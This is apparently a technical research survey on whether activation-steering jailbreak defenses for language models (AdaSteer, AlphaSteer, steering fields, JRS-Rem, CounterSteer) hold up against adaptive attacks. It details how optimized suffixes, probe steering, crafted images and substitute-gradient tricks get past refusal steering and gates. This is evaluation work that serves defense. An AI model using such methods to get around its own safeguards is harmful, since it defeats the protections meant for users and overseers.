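| Behavior | Method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
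| Answering in German (30 prompts) | Imitating suffix | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| | Ordinary GCG | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| | The vector itself | 90.0% | — |
| Harmful answers (22 prompts) | Imitating suffix | 27.3% | 40.9% |
| | Ordinary GCG | 13.6% | 50.0% |
| | The vector itself | 50.0% | — |

For German, the suffixes worked almost as well as the vector, and on a third model, Llama 3.2 3B, they succeeded on all 30 prompts. Akar also averaged the changes that the 30 Gemma suffixes made to the activations and added the result back as a steering vector, which made the model answer in German up to 80% of the time. So the suffixes acted at least partly like one shared vector, as the margin model assumes.

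Imitating the anti-refusal vector was harder. Gemma gave harmful answers to 6 of 22 requests with the suffixes and 11 with the vector. Without any suffix, the four models Akar tested gave harmful answers to 1 to 3 requests. On a looser check that only looks for refusal phrases, the suffixes succeeded 90.9% of the time. The model often stopped refusing without giving a harmful answer, so the vector itself may be a weak way to get one.

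The suffixes also did best when they imitated a weak or moderate vector. Their success fell as Akar made the vector stronger, even at strengths where the vector's own success held up. If the same is true of steered models, a developer could gain a lot by choosing a high but still usable strength, because the attacker's text would have to push correspondingly hard in the opposite direction.

These searches may understate what text can do. One suffix that Akar optimized on 22 requests together got harmful answers to 10 of them on Gemma. Suffixes optimized separately for each request got harmful answers to 6 of 22 requests drawn in the same way. An attacker can use the shared suffix on any request, so a good search for a single request should do at least as well. The individual searches may have ended too soon, or matching the vector's activations may be only loosely related to getting a harmful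 answer. Akar notes that a suffix can match the target closely and still fail.

Akar tested only undefended models, so any conclusion about steering defenses is an inference. The anti-refusal vector is the negative of the refusal direction that a defender adds. A suffix that imitated it perfectly, at the defender's own strength, would only return the model to its unsteered state, where it still refuses most harmful requests, so the attacker would need an additional push to get an answer. The suffixes also matched the vector only at the tokens before the answer, whereas a defender can keep adding the refusal vector to every token the model writes. Running Akar's search on a model with a refusal vector applied would show whether these obstacles matter in practice.

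### Fixed vectors under attack elsewhere

Few other teams have optimized prompts against a fixed vector. O'Brien and colleagues tested GCG suffixes optimized on the unsteered model, so their results don't show whether suffixes optimized against the steered model could overpower the steering. CounterSteer has been tested against more attacks of this kind, although it defends against prompt injection. The GCG search that used the exact vector was too weak to settle the question.

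Russinovich also used AutoDojo, an attack that repeatedly rewrites each planted instruction against the live, defended agent. After six rounds, it succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b with the defense and 67.3% without it. On Qwen3 30B, the figures were 18.8% and 73.0%. On gpt-oss-20b, the starting texts succeeded 14.7% of the time against the defense, so six rounds added less than three percentage points. The same optimization gained about seven points against each of the two strongest rival defenses. Russinovich did not test more than six rounds.

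This is better evidence for a fixed vector than the GCG result, because AutoDojo clearly works on the undefended agents. The attacker gained little by trying to outweigh the vector. Most of the successes came from texts that hardly relied on what the vector suppresses. In the banking tasks, for example, the winning text was a fake line item on a bill, which the agent paid because the user had asked it to pay the bill. The vector weakens the agent's tendency to treat retrieved text as an instruction, and a line item isn't an instruction. The bland corrections that changed the arguments of the agent's tool calls were similar, because Russinovich had fitted the vector to commands that included claims of authority, which these corrections lacked.

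Legitimate use also limits CounterSteer. On Qwen3 30B, the agent's performance on ordinary tasks starts to fall sharply just above the chosen strength, so the developer can't simply strengthen the vector to catch the remaining attacks. Up to that strength, CounterSteer can push hard against instructions because it acts only on the text that tools return, where few legitimate instructions should appear, and leaves the user's request alone. A fixed refusal vector lacks this advantage because the harmful request in a jailbreak comes from the user, in the same position as every harmless one, so the vector has to push on both.

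## Is steering that varies with the input harder to attack?

A fixed refusal vector raises every prompt's refusal margin by the same amount, so the harmless prompts limit how strong it can be. An edit computed from the activation can steer harmful prompts strongly and barely affect harmless ones, which loosens that limit. But the attacker's text also changes the activation, so the attacker can change the size of the edit.

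### A push that the attacker can turn down

In the invented example used for the fixed vector, a harmless question starts at a margin of −4 and a harmful request at +2. Suppose the defense gives each prompt a score from 0 (harmless-looking) to 1 (harmful-looking) and adds 8 times that score to the margin. The harmless question scores 0 and stays at −4, while the harmful request scores 1 and rises to +10. The fixed vector could add less than 4, so the new defense looks much stronger. The table shows what happens if the attacker's text also lowers the score.

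| Score of the attacker's prompt | Push toward refusal | Amount the text must still take off the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | more than 10 |
| 0.5 | +4 | more than 6 |
| 0.2 | +1.6 | more than 3.6 |
| 0 | 0 | more than 2 |

This is a smooth gate. CAST's gate instead applies the full push until the score falls below a threshold, then applies none. An attacker facing a smooth gate doesn't have to cross a threshold, because every reduction in the score weakens the push, and added text can outweigh what remains. But the smooth gate also still works on prompts that score just below where a hard gate would shut off. With a hard threshold of 0.4, a prompt scoring 0.39 would get no push, while the smooth gate would still add about 3 to its margin.

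### Two positions that set one strength

*AdaSteer* measures where a prompt lies along two directions. It starts from harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, and harmless requests that it answers. If $\mu$ is the average activation of the answered harmful requests, the directions are

$$d_R = \mathrm{mean}(h \text{ on refused harmful requests}) - \mu, \qquad d_H = \mathrm{mean}(h \text{ on answered harmless requests}) - \mu$$

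So $d_R$ points toward refusal. The paper calls $d_H$ the harmfulness direction, but it points toward harmless prompts. A prompt's positions are $p_R = d_R^\top(h-\mu)$ and $p_H = d_H^\top(h-\mu)$, and each position sets a strength through a fitted line:

$$\alpha_r = w_r\,p_R + b_r, \qquad \alpha_c = w_c\,p_H + b_c$$

To fit the first line, the team steered harmful requests that the model answered and recorded how much steering each needed before the model refused. For the second, it steered harmless requests that the model wrongly refused and recorded how much steering each needed to get an answer. A prompt further from refusal therefore gets a stronger push toward refusal, and a more harmless-looking prompt gets a stronger push toward compliance. The team caps both strengths because extreme values can garble the output.

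The defense then edits every layer and token:

$$h' = h + \alpha_r\,d_R + \alpha_c\,v_H, \qquad v_H = d_R\,(d_R^\top d_H)$$

As printed, *AdaSteer* adds a single refusal vector whose strength depends on two measurements, although the paper describes this as steering along two directions. The product $d_R^\top d_H$ is a single number, $k$, so $v_H$ is a multiple of $d_R$. The edit is $h' = h + (\alpha_r + k\alpha_c)\,d_R$, where the team picks the sign that makes the second term raise compliance.

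These are the averages on Llama 3.1 8B, for jailbreak prompts that the undefended model answers and for harmless prompts:

| Prompts | Position toward refusal, $p_R$ | Refusal strength, $\alpha_r$ | Position toward harmless, $p_H$ | Compliance strength, $\alpha_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| AutoDAN templates | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| Requests in cipher | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 |
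| Ordinary instructions | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| Safe questions that sound unsafe (XSTest) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

GCG prompts get the same refusal strength as safe questions. The two differ only in compliance strength, which depends on one number, $p_H$. To be steered like an ordinary instruction, a GCG prompt would need to raise its $p_H$ from about −17 to about 6. The compliance strength rises gradually, by a little under 0.01 per unit of $p_H$, so a suffix that covered half the distance would already weaken the defense.

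An attacker who moved a harmful prompt all the way into the region of safe ones might do better than by switching the defense off. With *AdaSteer* running, Llama 3.1 answered 97.9% of safe but alarming-sounding questions, compared with 94.4% without it, and Gemma 2 answered 92.8% instead of 86.3%. On these prompts, the steering seems to push the models toward answering overall, which is good for users with innocent questions but would have the same effect on a harmful prompt in the same region.

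The published results don't show how hard it is to reach that region. On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average defense success rate rose from 38.1% to 91.9% on Llama 3.1, from 41.4% to 91.7% on Qwen 2.5 and from 30.3% to 85.9% on Gemma 2. The defended model did worse than the undefended one only against GCG on Gemma 2, at 86% compared with 90%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The measurements also rest on only 15 answered harmful requests for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma, with equal numbers in the other groups. On Qwen 2.5, jailbreaks and harmless prompts had similar positions along $d_H$, so an attacker may have less distance to cover. The team attributes the good results on that model to further tuning on a validation set.

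### A matrix that reduces to one score

*AlphaSteer* replaces the fitted lines with a matrix. It begins by recording the activations of many harmless prompts and finding the directions in which they have almost no component. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions, so $Ph$ is close to zero for a harmless prompt. The method then fits a second matrix $\tilde\Delta$ by least squares so that $\tilde\Delta P h \approx r$ for harmful prompts, with a penalty on large values. The edit is

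$$h' = h + \alpha\,\tilde\Delta P h$$

If harmless prompts left some directions completely unused, the edit would be exactly zero on the prompts used to build $P$. In practice, the team computes the eigenvalues of the harmless activations, which measure how much the activations use each direction, and treats a chosen percentage of them as zero, starting from the smallest. The edit on harmless prompts is therefore small but not zero, and the team measured it to be much smaller than the edit on malicious prompts.

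The formula can be simplified further than the paper takes it. The least-squares target is the same vector $r$ for every harmful prompt, so the fitted matrix can only output multiples of $r$. Its closed-form solution has the form $\tilde\Delta P = r\,w^\top$ for some vector $w$, which gives

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w^\top h)\,r$$

This is gated addition with the yes-or-no gate replaced by a linear score, $w^\top h$, that is near 0 on harmless prompts and near 1 on the harmful prompts used for fitting. Although the steering matrix has millions of entries, its effect depends on the prompt only through this score, a single number per steered layer that an attacker can try to lower. The formula also allows negative scores, which would make the defense subtract the refusal vector and push the model toward compliance, though it may be impossible to write a harmful request with a negative score.

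*AlphaSteer* avoids the fixed vector's problem of making the model refuse harmless questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, it blocked 91.9% of ready-made jailbreak prompts while the model still answered 91.2% of XSTest questions, compared with 4.0% under the fixed vector. It blocked slightly fewer ready-made GCG prompts than the fixed vector (97% instead of 100%), but did better in the adaptive test described earlier, which ran GCG with the steering on. Because the score is linear, the gradient in that test reflected how each token changed the steering push, so the search was already optimizing to some extent for a smaller push.

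The score can also be small when the attacker does nothing to lower it. Nothing in the least-squares fit makes $w$ respond to directions that are absent from the harmful training prompts, so a new kind of jailbreak may barely raise the score. *Steering Beyond the Support* tested this by training *AlphaSteer* on some families of jailbreak and attacking Mistral-7B with the others. The results are average StrongReject scores, for which a judge model rates how harmful and specific each answer is, so they are not exact shares of successful attacks. The undefended column averages the paper's separate results for the same unseen families.

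| Jailbreak families in training | Unseen families, undefended | Unseen families, with *AlphaSteer* |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 59.0% | 32.3% |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 55.1% | 29.2% |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 56.3% | 29.6% |

*AlphaSteer* cut the harm from unseen attacks by about half on average, and adding attack families to its training set hardly changed this. The harm score for PAIR went from 38.5% to 37.5% to 35.7% as the training set grew, and fell to 7.8% only when the set included all six families. A rival team ran this test on a model that the *AlphaSteer* paper does not use in its main experiments. Still, the pattern fits the formula, so attackers may face only weak steering if they use a method missing from the defender's training data.

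### A slope learned from simulated jailbreaks

The defense in *Steering Beyond the Support* aims to fix this without collecting more jailbreaks. It trains a small neural network $f$, called a potential, which gives each activation a single number. The number works like height on a map: activations that lead to refusal sit on high ground and all others sit lower. Steering moves an activation uphill in 20 small steps:

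$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f(h^{(k)})$$

$\nabla f$ points in the direction where $f$ rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The direction and size of the push can therefore differ at every point, which is why the team calls it a steering field. One part of the training makes $f$ higher at refusal activations than at the others and discourages slopes steeper than 1. A heavily weighted second part flattens $f$ around harmless activations, and a third steepens it around jailbroken ones.

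In this design, the slope acts as the gate by setting how far each step moves the activation. On Mistral-7B, each step has size 0.2, so 20 steps along a slope of 1 would move an activation 4 units. Along a slope of 0.1, they would move it 0.4 units, which might not be enough to cause a refusal. Training deliberately makes the slope close to zero wherever prompts look harmless, so any prompt whose activation lands there gets almost no correction.

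To simulate jailbroken activations for training, the team starts with harmful requests that the model refuses and adds vectors at an early layer that cause large, consistent changes at a later one. It finds these vectors without examples of jailbreaks, and many of them work as jailbreaks. On average, 148 of 512 vectors got a harmful answer to a given prompt on Llama 3 8B, and 267 did on Mistral-7B. Training then alternates between finding vectors that move activations to places where the slope is weak and steepening the slope there. The defense is thus trained against a simulated attacker who aims for a small edit.

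The field was trained without real jailbreaks, yet its average StrongReject score across six attack families on Mistral-7B was 5.3%, compared with 5.9% for *AlphaSteer*, which was trained on all six. The two were also close on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. However, the field raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate from 1.7% to 20.7% on OR-Bench, a set of safe questions close to the boundary with harmful ones.

The team acknowledges that its simulations are not guaranteed to cover every failure. It expects gaps for requests in ciphers or encodings such as Base64, because its added vectors may barely reach the activations these requests produce. None of its six attack families uses a cipher. The concern is realistic, because *AlphaSteer* did worst on cipher prompts on Llama 3.1, blocking 63% of them but at least 92% of every other type.

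### Attacking the field on purpose

The two adaptive GCG searches described earlier, both on the defended Mistral-7B, used different losses. One rewarded only the target harmful answer. The other added the squared slope $\|\nabla f(h)\|^2$, which attacks a smooth gate directly by favoring suffixes that the field would correct only weakly.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | StrongReject score | Final loss of the search |
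|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defense | 63.34% | 0.33 |
| GCG not adapted to the field | 7.10% | — |
| GCG with the steering on | 12.55% | 0.96 |
| GCG with the steering on, also seeking a weak slope | 15.54% | 0.82 |

The attacker scored more than twice as high when it knew about the defense, but still about three-quarters lower than on the undefended model. This is one of the better results for any steering defense against an adaptive attack. Aiming for a small edit helped the attacker, but only modestly in this test.

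The losses suggest that the searches could have found better suffixes. The simpler search minimized only the loss on the harmful answer. The search for a weak slope minimized that loss plus a term that can't be negative, yet it finished with a lower total. Suffixes with a loss of 0.82 or less on the harmful answer alone must therefore exist, so the simpler search ended far from its best possible result. A longer run or several restarts might have raised the 12.55%, and probably the 15.54% as well.

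The gradients may also be a problem for the attack. The paper lists the potential as a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is made of linear pieces, each with a constant slope, so the gradient of the *squared slope* is zero almost everywhere. GCG uses gradients to shortlist tokens, so the term that rewards a weak slope would add nothing to the shortlist. It could only help GCG choose among tokens already on it. GCG would also treat the push as a fixed vector when shortlisting, because a tiny change to the activation leaves the slope unchanged.

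If the code matches the paper's description, the attack had less information to work with than it appears, and 15.54% is more of a minimum than an estimate. But the training step that looks for weak slopes would have the same problem, and the team found that this step improved the defense considerably, so the code may use a smoother function than the paper describes. Repeating the attack with a smooth stand-in for the potential, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding, would settle the matter.

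### Breaking *AdaSteer* from the inside

*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* reports breaking *AdaSteer* on all three of its models. The attacker can read and change the output of every part of the model while it runs, but does not compute gradients or write adversarial prompts. The attacker trains probes to distinguish activations that lead to compliance from those that lead to refusal, then pushes activations toward compliance. A judge model labels the answers, and the attacker uses the labels to improve the probes over several rounds.

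The team tested the attack on 200 harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with three judge models.

| Model running *AdaSteer* | Scores from the three judges |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65, 0.79, 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50, 0.51, 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62, 0.73, 0.82 |

Angular steering, an existing method that rotates activations, did about as well as the new attack on Llama and Qwen but failed on Gemma. Gemma is also the only one of the three models for which the paper reports the new attack's scores without *AdaSteer*, which were 0.65, 0.64 and 0.83. *AdaSteer* therefore lowered the scores on Gemma by 0.10 to 0.15, a small effect.

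The team added this test at a reviewer's request and drew the general conclusion that steering is "essentially an adapter", so a steering defense can hardly resist steering attacks better than fine-tuning does. The claim that steering is an adapter holds up well. For probe-based steering, the paper shows that the edit is a rank-one LoRA (a very simple matrix added to a model's calculations) plus a fixed vector. The same is true of *AlphaSteer*, because $h + \alpha(w^\top h)r$ equals $(I + \alpha\,r w^\top)h$. The match is less exact for *AdaSteer*, which caps its steering strengths and applies them at every layer, including layers where it did not measure them.

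The second half doesn't follow from the first, because adapters and fine-tuned models vary widely in how well they resist attack. It does fit the measurements, though. Scores against *AdaSteer* average 0.69 across models and judges, and the same attack averaged 0.70 on 12 models that developers had specially trained to resist jailbreaks. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that steering resists this attack about as poorly as retraining does. One of the 12, trained to withstand tampering with its weights, did noticeably better than most, with scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.50.

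This attacker can remove the adapter, as can anyone who runs the model, though the team doesn't say so. Removing it would only bring back the original model's refusals, so the attack also has to push toward compliance. The short appendix reports only final scores, so it doesn't show whether the attack overwhelmed *AdaSteer*'s push or shrank it. *AdaSteer* pushes activations that look harmless toward compliance, and the attack may even have increased that push, since it starts from probes that separate harmless prompts from harmful ones.

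### What is left for an attacker who can only send prompts

A customer of a hosted chatbot can't remove the edit or change the adapter or the weights. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering* states that its attack does not apply to a model that only accepts inputs, so the result on *AdaSteer* is little evidence of whether a prompt could get past it.

The same paper does test one way to turn an activation attack into an input. It steered a model toward compliance, recorded the activations, and optimized an image until the unsteered model produced similar activations in response to it. On GLM-4.6V-Flash, a reasoning model that accepts images, the three judges scored the image alone at 0.80, 0.97 and 0.98, direct steering at 0.71, 0.85 and 0.97, and plain harmful requests between 0.26 and 0.29. An attacker needs full access to the model to make such an image, but only has to upload it to use it.

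Neither of the two models in this test ran a steering defense, and the team chose images because it considers current text optimization too weak to show whether the method works. On Gemma 2 2B, Akar's text suffixes, which imitated a steering vector, got harmful answers about half as often as the vector itself. A service that accepts images therefore gives an attacker much finer control over activations, which helps against a smooth gate. A service that accepts only text may be safer, though none of these papers optimizes text to lower *AdaSteer*'s strengths or *AlphaSteer*'s score directly.

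*AlphaSteer* would be the best defense to test first, because its linear score gives a search accurate gradients. The test should add a reward for a low score to the usual GCG loss and record the size of the edit for every suffix that succeeds. If the successful suffixes mostly had small edits, the defender would need a better score, because raising $\alpha$ does little when the attacker has already made the score small. If they had large edits, the attack would be succeeding despite strong steering, and a larger $\alpha$ should help. To compare *AlphaSteer* with a fixed vector, the test should also set both defenses to refuse the same share of harmless prompts, so that the comparison reflects the extra strength that a smooth gate allows.

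## Do thresholds, clamps and projections stop attacks or only hide the gradient?

*AlphaSteer*'s score is linear, so an attacker can compute how each token changes the push toward refusal. Many other defenses contain a step that isn't smooth. CAST compares a score with a threshold, activation capping holds a component within bounds, and JRS-Rem deletes a component once it grows too large. GCG and similar searches use gradients to choose which changes to the prompt to try. If one of these steps makes the gradient uninformative, the search can fail, giving a low attack success rate even though prompts that beat the defense exist.

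### How a defense can hide its gradient

This is gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues found three ways a defense's design can cause it. A step with no derivative, or a numerically unstable one, makes the gradient missing or wrong. Random steps make each gradient a noisy sample. Long chains of repeated computation make gradients vanish or explode. They call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows necessarily from the design. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same three types.

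Attackers have standard methods for handling thresholds, clamps and projections. When a step has no useful derivative, they run the real defense forward, so the output is correct, but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backward. If the step barely changes its input, the approximation can be the identity function, which treats the step as absent in the backward pass. This simplest version is called a straight-through estimator.

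PixelDefend cleans up images with a generative model before classifying them. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy under attack and dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 9% with a substitute gradient, which approximates the cleaning step in the backward pass only. When they also used the approximation in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and worked much less well against thermometer encoding, presumably because the attacker is then optimizing against a different system.

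When a defense includes random steps, attackers average the gradient over many draws. One defense randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers thought that averaging over a large number of random choices would be computationally impossible. An attack that used averaging cut the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to make the gradient impossible to approximate. Their network keeps the *k* largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, which alters the later layers and makes the network's output jump. They argued that an attacker would have to replace this step with a smooth substitute in every layer, and that the errors would build up until the attack failed.

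Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around a clean image and found flat stretches separated by jumps, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. The gradient was correct on each flat stretch but useless for predicting the loss beyond it. Instead of approximating the layers, they estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and to 0.16% for the version with adversarial training.

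Their printed formula averages gradients at the perturbed points, but their text proposes using differences in the loss itself. This matters for thresholds because a gradient doesn't capture a jump in the loss, while the difference between loss values on either side of the jump does.

### What each edit does to the gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the edited activation $h'$. Backpropagation multiplies $g$ by the derivative of the edit to get the gradient with respect to the original activation $h$.

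| Edit | Derivative of $h'$ | Gradient with respect to $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on addition, $h + \alpha r$ | $I$ | $g$ |
| Hard gate, $h + \alpha r$ if $c^\top h > \theta$ | $I$ on both sides of $\theta$ | $g$ |
| Clamp, while it is active | $I - \hat v\hat v^\top$ | $g - (\hat v^\top g)\,\hat v$ |
| Removal of a component | $I - \hat v\hat v^\top$ | $g - (\hat v^\top g)\,\hat v$ |
| Linear score, $h + \alpha(w^\top h)\,r$ | $I + \alpha\, r w^\top$ | $g + \alpha\,(r^\top g)\,w$ |

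Gradients pass back unchanged through the addition of a constant vector. Moving the activation may change $g$ itself, but the attacker still gets an accurate gradient. Always-on addition therefore can't mask gradients, and if a competent search fails against it, the vector is probably making the attacker's task harder.

A hard gate has zero derivative away from its threshold. The attacker's gradient is therefore that of a model with a fixed refusal vector when the gate fires, and that of the undefended model otherwise. Neither gradient contains the condition vector $c$, so an attacker who follows the gradient tries to outweigh the refusal vector and can't see from it that a lower score would switch that vector off.

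A substitute gradient supplies the hint. The attacker replaces the yes-or-no gate, in the backward direction only, with a smooth S-shaped curve $\sigma(c^\top h - \theta)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The gradient becomes

$$g + \alpha\,\sigma'(c^\top h - \theta)\,(r^\top g)\,c$$

When more refusal raises the loss, $r^\top g$ is positive, so descending this gradient lowers the gate's score. Adding the score to the loss as a separate penalty has a similar effect, and JB-GCG got past JBShield's gate this way. By contrast, the linear score in the last row of the table gives the attacker a term along $w$ with no extra work.

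A hard gate hinders GCG less than it hinders image attacks, because GCG measures the exact loss of every candidate it tries and will see a sudden drop if a token swap happens to switch the gate off. The gate still hides gradient information that GCG uses to shortlist swaps, but trying larger batches of random candidates would partly make up for that.

Attackers can also estimate a gradient without derivatives. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) does this for a defense. Its jailbreak detector uses the gradient of a model's refusal rate, which can't be computed exactly because a keyword check labels each reply as a refusal or not. The detector adds small random vectors to the prompt's embeddings and measures how the refusal rate changes. With $N$ replies per measurement and $P$ random vectors, this takes $N(P+1)$ model calls. An attacker with a copy of a gated model could measure the gate's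 effect in the same way if some of the random vectors are large enough to cross the threshold.

Clamps and projections remove the gradient along $\hat v$ but leave it unchanged in every perpendicular direction. An active clamp fixes the component along $\hat v$ at $\tau$, so small changes to that component have no effect and the gradient along $\hat v$ is zero. Projection also removes only one direction, out of 4,096 in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. If the cosine similarity between the gradient $g$ and $\hat v$ is 0.5, the remaining gradient has 87% of its original length.

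ASTRA's edit is mostly smooth too. Wang and colleagues' full formula subtracts an average activation, measures the angle between the result and $\hat v$, then multiplies by the activation's length. This varies smoothly except at zero, where the edit switches on, and even there the edit grows from zero instead of jumping. On Qwen2-VL, the adaptive attack restored almost all of the attack's original success, so the gradient through the edit was good enough to use.

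### A two-dimensional example

In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, $x$ for harm and $y$ for refusal. A harmful request starts at $x = 3$, $y = 2$. One version of the defense always adds 4 to $y$, and another adds it only when $x$ is above 2. The model refuses if $y$ is positive after this step.

| Defense | Refusal margin at the start | Gradient $(x, y)$ | Shortest move that gets an answer |
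|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Always adds 4 | 6 | (0, 1) | 6 |
| Adds 4 if $x > 2$ | 6 | (0, 1) | 2.2 |
| The same gate, with a substitute gradient | 6 | (0.79, 1) | 2.2 |

With the hard gate, following the gradient means lowering $y$ by 6. A shorter route is to lower $x$ by 1, which switches the gate off, and $y$ by 2, a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} \approx 2.2$. An attacker who could move only 4 units would fail by following the true gradient and conclude that the gate was as strong as always-on steering. The substitute gradient points toward lower $x$ as well as lower $y$, so it leads toward the shorter route.

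We can replace the gate with a clamp that keeps $y$ at 3 or above, and set the refusal margin to $y + x/2$ so that the attacker can still lower it through $x$. Without the clamp, the margin starts at 3.5, its gradient is (0.5, 1), and the shortest successful move is about 3.1. With the clamp, the margin is $3 + x/2$ and its gradient is (0.5, 0), so the attacker has to bring $x$ from 3 to below −6, a move of 9. The clamp almost triples the distance, and the gradient lies along $x$, the only direction that can still lower the margin.

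### When a zero gradient is accurate

A gradient of zero can mean that the output doesn't change, or that it changes only in jumps. An attacker can find out which by making a large move in the direction with zero gradient and measuring the loss. For the clamp, the loss stays the same until $y$ rises above the floor, where the model refuses even more firmly, so the clamp is a real constraint on the attacker. For the hard gate, the same test with $x$ produces a sudden drop in the loss, which shows that the gate was masking the gradient.

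How well a real constraint works depends on whether the model relies on the direction it removes. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmful requests from the HADES benchmark paired with related images. Removing the jailbreak direction with JRS-Rem cut the ASR from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Removing the jailbreak direction at half strength gave 46.2%, so the effect grew with the size of the edit.

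The team also tried adding the jailbreak direction, instead of removing it, on requests the model had refused. This turned 67.7–80.1% of them into jailbreaks, depending on the strength, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. This is good evidence that the direction affects behavior on that model. But an attacker might still succeed using another direction, and later layers can rebuild a component that an earlier edit deleted.

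### Four warning signs

When a search fails, certain patterns suggest that the gradient is the cause. The image examples below come from Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al.

- The loss hardly moves, or moves erratically. Against k-Winners-Take-All, the loss fluctuated widely during a standard attack, which seemed to find its successes by chance.
- An attack that uses the defense's gradients does worse than one that ignores them. Images made on a different model cut the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded classifier to 67%, while its designers' own white-box attack left it at 80%.
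- Search without gradients beats search with them. Random perturbations brought one generative classifier below 50% accuracy within a few thousand tries, after the published gradient attacks had done little. The cause turned out to be noise in the defense's own scores.
- An attack with no real limits still fails. Against the same classifier, attacks that could change every pixel by half its range never brought accuracy to zero. That is enough freedom to turn any image uniform gray.

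All four need more care with language models. GCG often fails even on undefended models, so when a simple rewording beats it, as Russinovich's did against CounterSteer, the result may only show that text is hard to optimize. An evaluator should therefore run the same search with and without the defense and compare how far it falls behind the rewording in each case.

An unlimited attack is also harder to define. Any classifier fails if the attacker can replace the whole image, but a model may not know how to answer a harmful request. Wang and colleagues optimized images with no limit on pixel changes, and these got harmful answers from undefended MiniGPT-4 only 53.6% of the time.

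In their main results, the toxicity score on Qwen2-VL with ASTRA fell from 15.5% to 0.07% as the attacker's budget for changing the image grew. This drop isn't a sign of hidden gradients, even though a larger budget should help an attacker, because the team optimized the images on the undefended model and built a separate steering vector for each budget. No search ran against the defended model, so these figures can't show whether an attacker could use its gradients.

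### JRS-Rem: an informed attack that gained almost nothing

JRS-Rem combines a gate with a projection. It runs the model with and without the image and takes the difference between the two activations, $\Delta h$, as the shift that the image caused. If $d$ is the jailbreak direction, the part of the shift along it is $s = d^\top \Delta h$. The defense removes this part from the last token's activation, just before the model starts its answer, if the shift points closely enough along $d$:

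$$\hat h = h - s\,d \quad \text{if } \frac{s}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert} > 0.2$$

Above the threshold, the component of $\hat h$ along $d$ equals its value without the image, so the defense does constrain the attacker at that layer and token. Below the threshold, the whole shift stays. Because the test measures an angle, an attacker can keep a shift along $d$ by adding about 4.9 units of unrelated shift in other directions for every unit along $d$.

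The JRS-Rem team attacked this defense with a single image patch that covered the top quarter of each picture and had to work for all 100 harmful requests in the test. The search ran through the defended model, with exact gradients for the projection and a straight-through estimator for the gate. It also penalized shifts that came within 0.02 of the threshold, with three different penalty weights. The team therefore anticipated the masking problem. In the table, the first row comes from the full HADES test with the same kind of image, and the others from the 100 examples.

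| Image | ASR without JRS-Rem | ASR with JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|
| No patch (full test) | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Patch optimized without the defense | 79% | 12% |
| Patch optimized with the defense, penalty weight 0.1 | — | 14% |
| Patch optimized with the defense, penalty weight 1 | — | 6% |
| Patch optimized with the defense, penalty weight 10 | — | 12% |

The informed attack did worse than the uninformed one at the middle weight and no better at the highest, which is a warning sign that the defense may only be hiding the gradient. An informed attacker could always have submitted the uninformed patch, so the informed attack should have done at least as well. The team optimized and scored each patch on the same 100 examples, so a failure to generalize can't explain this, but with so few examples the result could be due to chance.

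The first row suggests a more basic problem with the search. Without the defense, the model gave more harmful answers to pictures without a patch than to pictures with one. With the defense on, the best patch beat having no patch by less than two points. The patch covers a quarter of the picture and may have hidden content that was helping the attacker. Whatever the reason, the search had no visible success even against the undefended model, so its failure against JRS-Rem is weak evidence that the defense works.

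The results at the three penalty weights fit this account. At the lowest weight, the penalty can't exceed about 0.08, so that search mostly ignored the gate and aimed for an agreeable answer through the defended model. It got the best result of the three. If the searches had worked by evading the gate, results should have improved as the weight increased, or at least shown some trend.

In this test, JRS-Rem stops most ordinary harmful images from the benchmark on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but at least 14 of the 100 requests still get through. The test doesn't show that gradients through the defense are masked or that a stronger image would fail.

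The published patches could already give a better estimate. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. For the four patches, this would give a figure between 14% and 44%, depending on how much their successes overlap.

It is also easy to test JRS-Rem's projection without the gate. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to zero barely changed the protection, with an ASR of 11.4% instead of 12.4%, but it lowered the score on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions, by 4.7 points. At zero, the edit removes any positive shift along $d$ and no longer jumps, so an attacker would have accurate gradients without a substitute. A search against this version, with a separate image for each request, would show whether the projection alone is enough to stop attacks.

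### The state-space detector: a score that moved by 0.006

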